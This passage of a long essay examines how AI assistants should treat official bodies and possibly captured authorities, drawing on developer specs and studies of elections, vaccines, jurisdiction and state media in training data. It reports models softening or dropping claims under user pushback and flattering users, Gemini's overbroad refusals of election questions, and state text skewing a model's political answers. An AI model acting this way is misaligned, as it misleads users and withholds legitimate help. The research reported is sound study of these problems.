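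Another objection is that ratings lag behind events. Indices of whole countries lag the most. V-Dem, a Swedish research project in which experts rate democracies, usually publishes in March for the year before, so its ratings for 2025 came out months after the CDC changed its page. Country indices are also too coarse to distinguish one agency from another. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)*, a private assessment, rates the agency "low credibility" and its country "mostly free".

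It is better to score the body itself and to review the score whenever something important happens to it. Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine committee in June 2025, and Monarez lost her job in August. An assessor watching for such events would have lowered the agency's score for independence before the autism page changed in November. In Venezuela, there was a similar warning two months before the vote, when the council withdrew its invitation to the European Union's observers. But a dismissal doesn't prove that an agency's next statement will be false, so the assistant should check the agency's statements more carefully rather than assume they are wrong.

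The criteria might also put poor bodies at a disadvantage. A small health ministry may have no statisticians to publish data and no money for accreditation. YouTube's arrangements already favour large markets, since a ministry outside the eleven countries has to ask for a label that others get automatically. An assessor should check whether a body that falls short lacks the means or is unwilling. Kenya is far poorer than the United States, but in 2022 its electoral commission posted photographs of the result forms from more than 46,000 polling stations. When four of the seven commissioners disowned the result, anyone could add up the forms. Venezuela's electoral council can't credibly blame a lack of means for not publishing its tally sheets, since opposition volunteers managed to post most of them. If a body does lack the means, the assistant can treat its statements as uncertain without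 suspecting it of hiding something.

Governments will contest their scores, and some may be right. An assessor can invite them to reply, publish the reply next to the score and change the score if the evidence warrants it. This is fair to a government that acts in good faith. Venezuela's electoral council could have quickly raised its score for published data by posting its own copies of the tally sheets. A government acting in bad faith may instead threaten to block the assistant.

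The NAM group's preference for descriptions over labels helps with both kinds of government. If a user in Caracas asks how people voted in 2024, the assistant can say that the electoral council never published results by polling station, and that the tally sheets the opposition collected show a different winner, without calling the council untrustworthy. The council could dispute the word "untrustworthy" indefinitely, but it could disprove the first statement only by publishing those results.

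## The view that the assistant should weigh the evidence and report disagreement

The first four views tell an assistant how to choose an official body to rely on. Supporters of the fifth view want the assistant to examine the evidence for itself and treat an official statement as one piece of it. Some want the assistant to reach its own conclusion and state it with the confidence the evidence justifies, even when a government agency has concluded otherwise. Others want it to report who holds which position and leave the choice to the user.

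Both camps are discussing questions of fact, so an assistant that finds a registration deadline unreasonable still has to give the voter the actual date.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Claude's constitution supports both weighing the evidence and reporting disagreement. Its clause on calibration lets Claude depart from the positions of official bodies. Anthropic also wants Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty, which it calls "epistemic cowardice". But Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. On political and social topics, Claude should by default avoid offering unsolicited political opinions and try to present several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral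 consensus".

That condition ties balance to the state of the research, so disagreement from somebody important is not enough to require it. On this reading, the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism doesn't oblige Claude to present two sides, because the revision doesn't change what the Danish studies found. Claude still has to weigh the evidence to judge whether a consensus exists.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The newest version followed on 29 October, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out the five values behind it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the value of honesty and transparency as including being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about,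 and the value of human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These two values favour stating a conclusion and leaving it to the user, respectively.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer plainly, "without resorting to false neutrality", where no valid opposing perspective exists. A model could explain that a theory had no evidence behind it, but it wasn't supposed to try to persuade the user. It was supposed to give the same facts however the question was phrased. OpenAI also counted deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission.

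One example of a question that deserved a plain answer was whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Nobody disputes that they should, so the example doesn't help much when research contradicts a claim that a national health agency considers possible.

The two companies agree that a model shouldn't evade questions with vague answers or adjust the facts to please the user. They differ on persuasion, since Anthropic lets Claude try to change people's beliefs with evidence and well-reasoned arguments. They also differ on what a business building on the model may change. The 2025 Spec let such a business override the defaults of honesty and objectivity, but Anthropic doesn't allow a business to have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. A ministry that wanted its chatbot to deny an outbreak would therefore be asking Claude to break its honesty rules. With an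 OpenAI model, preventing the denial would depend more on OpenAI enforcing its usage policies against the ministry.

### The case for an independent judgement

An assistant that defers to an agency repeats the agency's mistakes. If it treats the agency's statements as evidence instead, it can give them less weight as the agency becomes less reliable, without first declaring the whole agency captured.

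An assistant could apply Goldman's ratio as follows (all figures are invented). Suppose that studies have left the odds at 1,000 to 1 against a vaccine causing some disease, and the national health agency then announces that it does. If the agency would make this announcement 90% of the time when it was true and 1% of the time when it was false, the ratio is 90. The odds fall to about 11 to 1, and the assistant should take the warning seriously. Now suppose that political appointees write the agency's pages and would make the same announcement 45% of the time when it was false. The ratio is then 2, the odds fall only to 500 to 1, and the announcement should barely change the assistant's view.

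Supporters also argue that deference can be dishonest. If an assistant's reading of the research clearly contradicts a ministry's claim, and it repeats the claim because the ministry published it, it is telling the user something it has good reason to think false.

The problem is that the assistant has to guess the 45%, because nobody has measured how often an agency under particular leaders raises false alarms. The guess is partly a political judgement about those leaders, and the assistant may apply it in millions of conversations. A doctor who distrusts the CDC can mislead only her own patients, who can ask another doctor or complain to a licensing board. Someone who asks an assistant may never learn that a guess about the agency shaped the answer, and has nobody to appeal to.

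Anthropic's constitution raises the same worry, warning that nudging people towards Claude's views could have an outsized effect on society and make opinions more alike. In discussing when Claude should act independently, it adds that errors can repeat across conversations and that somebody may be deliberately deceiving the model. It also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. If 1,000 parents ask about a vaccine, a wrong answer could lead some to refuse a safe vaccine or accept a dangerous one.

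Publishing the rules helps a little, but in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that if Anthropic thinks its document is inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a more suitable version. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and changed parts of it where they didn't. A survey like this can support a general rule such as "follow the evidence", but it can't check an assistant's judgement that a particular agency is wrong, which people are most likely to contest.

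A better safeguard is for the assistant to show its reasons. If it names the studies it relied on and states the agency's contrary position, a user or a journalist can find the mistake. Without those reasons, the first form would require people to trust a company's model instead of a public body, and it's hard to see why they should.

### The case for reporting who says what

Supporters of the second form want to avoid that swap. A sentence such as "the CDC says studies have not ruled out a link" is easy to check and stays true whoever is right about vaccines. The developer doesn't have to estimate anybody's rate of false alarms. The approach also suits questions on which well-informed people differ, such as when women should start having mammograms. A single verdict from the assistant would hide that the answer depends partly on how a woman weighs an earlier diagnosis against a false alarm.

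The two forms give quite different answers when the research is strong. Suppose a father in Ohio asks whether the MMR vaccine could give his daughter autism. An assistant following the first form might write:

> Vaccines almost certainly don't cause autism. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no more autism among those who had the MMR vaccine than among those who didn't. Since November 2025, the CDC has said on its website that studies haven't ruled out a link between vaccines and autism. No study can rule out a very small effect, but there is no good evidence of one.

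An assistant following the second form might write:

> Health authorities disagree about whether vaccines are linked to autism. The CDC says studies have not ruled out a link. The American Academy of Pediatrics and a World Health Organization committee say the evidence shows no link. You may want to read both positions and talk to your daughter's doctor.

Each sentence in the second answer is defensible. The father learns that there is a dispute, who is in it and whom he could ask. He doesn't learn that anyone has studied the question in hundreds of thousands of children, or that the CDC changed its position only recently. He could reasonably conclude that experts are divided. The first answer gives him a conclusion and a reason he can look up, but he has to trust the assistant to have picked a representative study. If it hadn't, the first answer would leave him worse off than the second.

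The second answer also falls short of the developers' own standards. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to create false impressions, even through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis, and leaving out the Danish research comes close to what OpenAI called lying by omission.

The case would be different if the father had asked only for the CDC's position. The constitution lets Claude answer within a framework when the context makes that clear, such as explaining what a tarot card means without debating tarot. It advises more care where harm is possible, as with alternative medicine. An assistant could therefore report the CDC's position as asked and add one sentence about the research.

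### False balance

Critics accuse the second answer of false balance, which means presenting a well-supported finding and its rejection as comparably credible. Journalists have long had this problem. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined articles about global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it.

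Balanced reports can mislead readers. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read different news articles, some of which gave claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism. People who read the balanced version were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think, wrongly, that experts were divided.

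*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version of the Spec, proposes that a model should separate empirical claims from value judgements and tell the user which is which, instead of presenting "both sides". For the father in Ohio, whether the MMR vaccine causes autism is an empirical question that the assistant can answer. How much remaining uncertainty to accept on his daughter's behalf is partly up to him.

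The second form also requires judgement, because the assistant has to choose whose views to report. If it mentions the CDC and the paediatricians but leaves out a homeopath's blog, it has already decided whose opinion counts. It may as well also explain the basis for each side's position. A report that did this properly would contain nearly everything in the first answer, and the two forms would differ only in whether the assistant also states a conclusion. It probably should when the studies are large and their results are consistent, since those results answer the father's question.

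### How models respond to pressure

An assistant may give false balance when users push it, even if its developer didn't intend this. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this on three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) with questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Each question came with a signal that the user was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon collected well over 100,000 responses and counted phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or presented two sides.

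None of the models resorted to false balance. On climate, Llama asserted the consensus about three times as often to a strong sceptic as to a neutral user (a rate of 0.185, up from 0.066). Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 and its tone softened, while Mistral's rate rose by only 0.002. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and rated the one written for the sceptic more assertive 63.6% of the time, so the change wasn't limited to stock phrases.

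The results on vaccines were less reassuring. Llama's assertion of the consensus rose by 0.133 when a sceptical user repeated a myth about climate, but fell by 0.050 when the myth was about vaccines. Qwen behaved much the same on factual questions in both subjects. A developer that had tested Llama only on climate would have missed the drop on vaccines.

The results changed again in longer conversations. As scepticism about climate grew over five turns, Llama's average assertiveness barely changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of fact became less assertive by 0.38 and its corrections of myths became more assertive by 0.50. Mistral, which had seemed unaffected by scepticism, began to counter it.

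Cheon also examined whether the models' internal states reflected the user's doubt. A simple classifier distinguished neutral from strongly sceptical prompts with 100% accuracy in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% in Mistral. Mistral may therefore have held steady because its internal states hardly reflected the scepticism. A further experiment that altered Llama's internal states was inconclusive.

These models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading assistant is likely to have, and the tests of longer conversations used few questions. The pressure also came only from users. A model that keeps its answer when a father doubts it might still change it when a web search returns the same doubt on a CDC page, because models tend to prefer government sources.

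Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested larger and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They asked 14 models 210 questions, challenged the answers in various ways and collected 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18% and dropped it in 15%. In 85% of replies they validated the user in some way, and when they apologized, they usually kept their claim unchanged.

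GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model did so in 40%, so "the assistant's own judgement" differs considerably between products. Standing firm is only good if the claim was right, and the study didn't score the claims for accuracy. The models also had no web search.

In an audit published in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested the accuracy of five chatbots. In February 2025, they asked each chatbot 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated half of the 250 answers problematic, and about a fifth highly problematic. The answers on vaccines and cancer were better than the rest. The researchers had written the questions to draw out misinformation, so ordinary users would probably see fewer bad answers.

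The audit is a poor guide to current assistants. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, from the service in February 2026. In OpenAI's own tests, newer models follow its Model Spec more often than GPT-4o did, but not always. It reports 72% compliance for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These tests cover tone and personality as well as honesty, so they don't measure accuracy on health questions.

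### Declining to answer

A developer can avoid both forms by having its assistant decline to answer and send the user elsewhere. In March 2024, Google announced that it had begun, out of caution, restricting the election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer. Gemini directed people who asked such questions to Google Search.

The restriction was defensible for deadlines and polling places. A chatbot working from old training data could easily give the wrong date, and a search would usually turn up the election office's page. But the restriction blocked many other answers too, including basic facts. When the news site TechCrunch tested Gemini a year later, the chatbot sometimes wouldn't name the sitting US president.

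By the 2026 midterms, Google was taking a different approach. It planned voting and results tools for the Gemini app that would answer these questions and name a source.

OpenAI and Anthropic both discourage refusal in their documents. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "refusing to discuss a polarizing topic or event is itself a form of agenda", and gave a refusal to explain the Tiananmen Square killings as an example of what its models shouldn't do. Anthropic writes in its constitution that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Both companies still require refusal in some cases, such as requests for help with weapons.

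Refusal also isn't fully neutral, because the developer has to choose where to send people. An assistant that declined to discuss vaccines and autism might send the father in Ohio to the CDC, where he would read only the revised page, or to the American Academy of Pediatrics, where he would read the opposite. Either way, the developer would have deferred to one of the two bodies, and the father would have no way of knowing that it had made a choice.

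Sending people to a professional is a milder version of the same policy, and models already do it often. Alnasser and colleagues found that, when challenged, models deferred to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice, but in only 6% of replies to factual questions. That difference is sensible, since the assistant can't examine the daughter as a doctor can. But the father's question about MMR is factual, so the assistant can answer it before suggesting a doctor, and a family without a doctor may get no other answer.

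Declining to answer makes most sense when the answer is changing by the hour and a competent office is about to publish it, as when a court rules on mail ballots the day before an election. The assistant should then explain why it won't guess and link to that office, since a general suggestion to search the web would leave the voter to find the office herself.

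## Whether assistants find the right jurisdiction and send people to the right office

Under all five views, an assistant has to know whose rules apply before it can send anyone to the right office. An assistant that follows the medical consensus on a baby's vaccines still has to know whether the baby lives in Denmark, and one that accepts whichever government controls a town has to know which town the user means. But someone who asks "When does registration close?" already knows where she votes, so she may not notice that she hasn't said.

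If the user doesn't name a place, the assistant can ask for one, cover several in its answer, or assume one. The assumed country or region is its jurisdictional default. The assistant can base this default on the language of the question, the device's location, or any information it has about the user's residence and nationality.

### Four clues that can disagree

For most people, all four clues point to the same country. An exception is an American who grew up in Phoenix, lives in Madrid and writes to ChatGPT in Spanish. Her language, phone and home address suggest Spain, but she wants to vote in the US midterms. American law lets citizens abroad vote in the state where they last lived, so the office she needs is in Arizona. Only her nationality points to the US, and it doesn't identify the state.

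A worker employed across a border may need two countries' rules. Suppose a Portuguese woman lives in Strasbourg, France, and works in Kehl, Germany. She generally pays into German social insurance because she works there, but she pays income tax in France under a treaty for border workers. If she asks about both in Portuguese, her language suggests Portugal, whose rules apply to neither question. Her phone's location is also an unreliable guide, because it changes from one country to the other during the workday while the rules that apply to her stay the same.

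The best clue to which country's rules apply depends on the question. Nationality and last residence matter most for voting from abroad, and workplace and residence matter most for tax. In an emergency, usually only the phone's location matters, since a tourist who collapses in Bangkok needs the Thai ambulance number. The only clue a model always has is the language of the question, which hardly ever decides whose rules apply and just makes some countries more likely than others.

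### What models assume when nobody names a country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested how far the language of a prompt affects which country's rules models assume. They wrote 60 short prompts in both English and Mandarin Chinese about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", that named no country, statute or agency. Seven models answered each version with no system prompt, with one asking for a direct and concise answer, and with one demanding a single best answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's rules each one assumed, if any.

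With no system prompt, about 24% of the models' answers to English prompts assumed US rules, and most of the rest compared several countries or kept to general principles. About 51% of answers to Chinese prompts assumed China's rules. Asking for a concise answer changed these figures only modestly. Demanding a single answer raised the share assuming US rules to 74.5% in English. In Chinese, the share assuming China's rules rose only slightly, to 53.3%, and most of the other answers stayed general.

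The table gives the share of each model's answers that assumed the rules of its developer's own country, with the three conditions combined.

| Model | Developer's country | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | 53.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | US | 49.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | US | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | China | 3.3% | 68.3% |
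| DeepSeek-Chat | China | 6.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | China | 0.0% | 37.8% |

The language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based. American models almost never assumed US rules when they answered in Chinese. When the models had to pick one answer in English, the Chinese models chose US rules 81.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the American models.

Assuming China's rules has some basis, because the prompts used simplified characters and most people who write those live in mainland China. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't offer their assistants there, so someone who writes to Claude in Chinese is much more likely than the average Chinese speaker to live elsewhere. A nurse from Chengdu who works in Melbourne and asks about overtime would get an answer based on Chinese labour law. In every condition, at most 1.1% of answers to Chinese prompts assumed the rules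 of a single place other than China or the United States, such as Singapore.

All seven models showed the effect under all three conditions, so its direction is well established, but its size is much less certain with so few models. With no system prompt, the American models were 42.5 percentage points more likely to assume China's rules when asked in Chinese than in English (95% interval 17.1 to 65.0). A second coder relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them, so the labels are reasonably reliable.

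The prompts are further from real use, because people rarely type a bare noun phrase and often mention a city or currency that reveals the country. The researchers supplied no location, while a consumer app may pass one to the model. They also measured what models wrote, not whether anybody relied on it. As evidence of harm, Wang and Suresh cite a Canadian business magazine's report that accountants were correcting AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians. They also cite a British guide that warns of chatbots applying foreign employment law and missing tribunal deadlines.

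### How often the American answer turns up

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 44 questions whose answers vary by place, such as the emergency phone number or the date the tax year ends. The questions covered 12 languages and 49 countries and regions. In the 11 languages other than English, half of the models' responses included the US answer. Coincidence would account for about 26%, because some other countries share the US drinking age or emergency number.

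This seems to conflict with the American models' near-total avoidance of US rules in Chinese, but the two studies counted different things. Wang and Suresh recorded the main country that an answer relied on, while Mor-Lan and colleagues counted every response that included the US answer as an option. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. A Korean user who sees South Korea's dialling code followed by the American code loses only a few seconds. The misleading responses were the 6.5% in which the American answer replaced the local one. For example, a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the US Constitution.

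Within a language, the models tended to give answers for places with more speakers. In Spanish, they gave answers for the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than those countries' share, and answers for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. Any one guess is sensible, since a Spanish speaker is more likely to be Mexican than Honduran, but over millions of conversations people in the same small countries repeatedly get the wrong country's answer.

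Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after developers had post-trained them to follow instructions. The post-trained versions listed more countries' answers per question, which helped the smaller countries, but the extra answer was disproportionately the American one. Naming the country didn't completely remove the tendency to give the US answer. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time when told the country, US answers made up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes.

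*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tendency in answers to 3,077 English-language questions that real people had typed into chatbots. An answer failed if it relied on American agencies, laws or dollar figures without a caveat when the user had given no sign of being in the United States. For example, when one user asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, the model listed the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of Agriculture and county assessors' offices.

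On average, 9.13% of answers failed without web search and 13.13% failed with it. These rates are far lower than Wang and Suresh's because many of the questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have the same answer everywhere. On factual questions, search raised the failure rate from 10.6% to 21.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 4.9% to 8.0% for GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 14.2% to 9.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One possible reason for the increases is that an English search with no location returns many American pages.

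Small differences between these rates mean little, because the two people who checked a sample by hand often disagreed about what counted as a US default. Their agreement was 0.28, and only 0.40 after discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The significance tests also covered only whether search lowered the failure rate, which it did for Gemini alone, so nobody has tested whether the rise for Claude could be due to chance. Still, the results don't support the hope that letting a model search will stop it from assuming the wrong country.

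### Crisis lines

Defaulting to the wrong country does the most harm when the user has no time to notice the mistake. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland posed as suicidal users of mental health apps and general chatbots. Scienceline reports that 23 of the 29 chatbots suggested emergency care. According to the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, most gave phone numbers meant for the United States, and only just over half could give the right one even after the user had entered a location. Failing at that point is worse than a bad default, because the chatbot had the user's location.

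The largest developers have partly solved this by taking the choice away from the model. OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* explains that the company works with a partner, ThroughLine, to show helplines based on the user's location. That is the right basis when someone needs help where they are. But a father in Toronto who is worried about his daughter in Lyon would see Canadian helplines unless he mentions where she is and the system uses that information.

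### Election answers when the state is known

An assistant can identify the right place and still get its rules wrong. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested this in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). It asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions and five loaded ones about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Every ordinary question named a state or a place in it. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or a history of controversy, so these were harder cases than usual.

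On ordinary questions, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. Another 12% of English answers and 18% of Spanish ones were outdated or wrong. Most of the remaining gap came from omissions, as Spanish answers more often gave the right basic rule but left out a deadline or exception the voter needed to act on it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% in English and 82% in Spanish. Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61% and 38%, and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

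Many of the errors involved rules that had changed. All six models gave an outdated account of Pennsylvania's undated mail ballots in at least one language. In Arizona, voters in 2026 had five calendar days after the election to fix a signature that didn't match, but every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so the deadline was Sunday 8 November, but under the old rule it would have been Tuesday 10 November. A voter who relied on the old rule could have missed the deadline by two days.

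Voters who already know what to ask are also likely to get better answers. Utah tells people who vote by mail to write four digits of an ID number on their ballot, but in 2026 officials could still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only 4 of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail in Utah explained it.

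The audit included questions from voters abroad, such as "I'm a US citizen living overseas, how can I vote in Arizona?" But the researchers set each query's location to the state it asked about, so the models never had to handle a query sent from Madrid about voting in Arizona. None of the tests described so far gave a model conflicting clues of this kind about a user, although these are the cases in which a default causes harm.

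### Which sources the accurate models cited

ISD found no clear relationship between how often a model cited official sources and how accurate its answers were. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations for ordinary questions and 38% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, yet these were the two most accurate models, with Gemini at 84% in English. Gemini also cited about three times as many sources, including civic groups and sites such as Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.

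This result is some evidence against the view that an assistant should cite only the responsible office, but it doesn't show that official sources don't matter. Civic groups mostly repeat what election offices publish, so Gemini may have been getting the same information indirectly. Six models are also too few to separate the effect of a model's sources from that of its general ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered far fewer questions completely than GPT-5.5, which cost about ten times as much per answer.

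Whether the model cited any source mattered more than what kind of source it cited. Only about a third of answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. These answers probably came from models that hadn't searched the web. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of searching, since weaker models may also search less. Still, answers about current election rules seem to improve because the model has read something recent, and it seems to matter less whether a government or a careful non-profit published it.

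de la Fuente and colleagues also advise election officials to look for stale pages and old PDFs on their own sites, because assistants read those too.

### Correct answers that don't name the office

States United's study of ChatGPT and Google's AI found much better accuracy. In the first round, in autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained factual errors. The second round, in January and February 2026, found no factual errors in 402 responses. ISD found plenty of errors a few months later, but it asked harder questions. States United's questions covered three states and were mostly about how to register, when the election was and who was running. Models now seem reliable on these basic facts but much less reliable on exceptions and recent changes.

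ChatGPT made no errors, but it mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its answers. It gave about ten links per answer, and more than two fifths of all the links in the study went to state or local government. But a voter can't easily tell which of ten links belongs to the office that will process her form.

ChatGPT mentioned the state's site in 88.2% of its answers about where to find the closest polling place, compared with 33.6% of its other answers. States United explains that the model didn't have the voter's address and couldn't match it to a precinct map, so its only sensible option was to send the voter to the state's lookup tool. It could write a complete-looking answer about a registration deadline, and it usually did so without referring the voter to the state. Models seem more likely to refer people when they can't answer than when a mistake would do serious harm.

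ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and it relied heavily on Wikipedia for those answers. Answers about candidates almost never linked directly to state election sites, although the state keeps the official list. The model had enough names to answer and no obvious sign that some were missing.

Earlier models also often gave accurate answers without referring people to help. SPRC's *ChatGPT’s Responses to Suicide, Addiction, Sexual Assault Crises Raise Questions* (2023) describes a test in which 91% of ChatGPT's answers to 23 health questions were accurate but only 22% referred the user to anyone who could help. The model is long out of date, but its answers show a pattern similar to the one in the election study.

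Google made the opposite mistake when, around 2 February, it began to replace its written summaries with a bare list of links. The summaries had named a state election site in 55.6% of responses. States United scored the lists at 0% for referral because they contain no text that recommends a site. That is a little harsh, since the lists seen by users who weren't signed in averaged 1.6 links to state government pages. But those lists averaged nearly ten links in all, with nothing to show a voter where to start.

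### Tests in Britain

Comparable audits outside the United States are fewer and smaller. Demos, a British think tank, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election. Local Government Lawyer reports that the errors included the wrong election date, an invented candidate and wrong information about whether voters needed ID.

The last of these is an easy mistake to make about jurisdiction. Voters in Scotland must show photo ID in elections to the UK Parliament but not in elections to the Scottish Parliament, so the rules can differ for the same person at the same polling place. An assistant can't determine from any of the four clues which election she means, so it has to ask or work it out from the date.

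### What an official link is good for

Developers sometimes respond to errors like these by pointing out that users can check the answers. In the BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, a report on a test before the Welsh, Scottish and English votes in May 2026, Microsoft replied that its Copilot assistant encouraged users to verify details. Links make that possible. For example, an Arizona voter who gets the wrong deadline for fixing her signature from an assistant can find the right one by following a link to a current state page.

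She has to follow the link, though, and few people may do so. Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Most of those searches were surely about less important things than voting, and someone who fears losing her vote may be more likely to click. Neither States United nor ISD measured clicks, and there seem to be no published figures on how many voters follow an assistant's link to an election office. Until there are, it would be unwise to rely on a link to protect voters from a wrong answer.

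A link also gives the user work to do. This is reasonable when she asks for her polling place, where a referral is enough because the state's tool needs her address and gives her a definite answer. It is less reasonable when she asks for a deadline that the assistant could have looked up, and Google's lists helped her about as much as an ordinary search would have. A user who asked in Spanish will find the link even harder to use if the office's page is only in English, and her answer was also more likely to be incomplete.

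An assistant can make its answer easier to verify by saying what to check. From "Arizona changed this deadline recently, so confirm the date with your county recorder," a voter learns which part of the answer is uncertain and who can settle it. She learns neither from a general reminder to verify important information. Any link the assistant gives also has to work. In *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, three raters tried the hotline links in the app Youper and found that some did nothing, while one opened Wikipedia's list of crisis lines around the world.

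A working link to an election office is useless if the office is in the wrong country. The American in Madrid could receive correct instructions for registering in Spain, with a link to the Spanish authorities. Wang and Suresh recommend that an assistant ask for the location when the answer depends on it, or else begin its answer by stating which place it has assumed. Constant questions would annoy people, particularly newcomers who don't know the local terms, but stating the assumption takes only a few words. If the answer begins "For elections in Spain", she can see the mistake before clicking the link.

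## Whether a model can recognise a captured authority

After an assistant finds the right office in the right country, it still has to judge whether to believe what the office says. Under the fourth and fifth views, it should discount the factual claims of a captured authority. People could score some bodies in advance against the criteria of independence and openness, but nobody will score every ministry a user might ask about. The model would have to recognise capture in the rest by itself, which may be difficult because it learned much of what it knows about governments from text that governments wrote.

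### State media in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues examined this problem in six studies, five of them on China, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers or selected for an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, and found matches in about 3.1 million documents. That is only 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

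Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Removing those sites from the training data would therefore leave most of the state's wording in place. The copies also rarely show where the wording came from, so a model can't learn to associate it with the state.

Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so in the second study the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the wider Chinese web. The state's text was probably in their training data.

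Neither study shows that this text changes a model's answers. To test this, the researchers took Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese, and continued its training on one of three kinds of text: scripted state news, other news from state-controlled outlets, or general Chinese web pages. Every version then got the same post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions about China's government were more favourable than the original's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles gave the answer "China is a democratic country".

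Of the six studies, only this third one shows state text causing a change in a model's answers, because the researchers chose the text and kept the rest of the training the same. It can't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. One of *Nature*'s referees objected that a small model trained on almost nothing but state news would come to resemble it, and the researchers accepted that the experiment was only suggestive. The state text also came late in training, when new text tends to have more influence.

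### The same question in two languages

The fourth study compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each had come from, and asked which was more favourable to China. For GPT-3.5, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is about chance. When a model judged the answers, it picked the answer to the Chinese-language question more often for larger models than for smaller ones (88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet). A fifth study found the same pattern with about 950 questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or Chinese question-and-answer sites.

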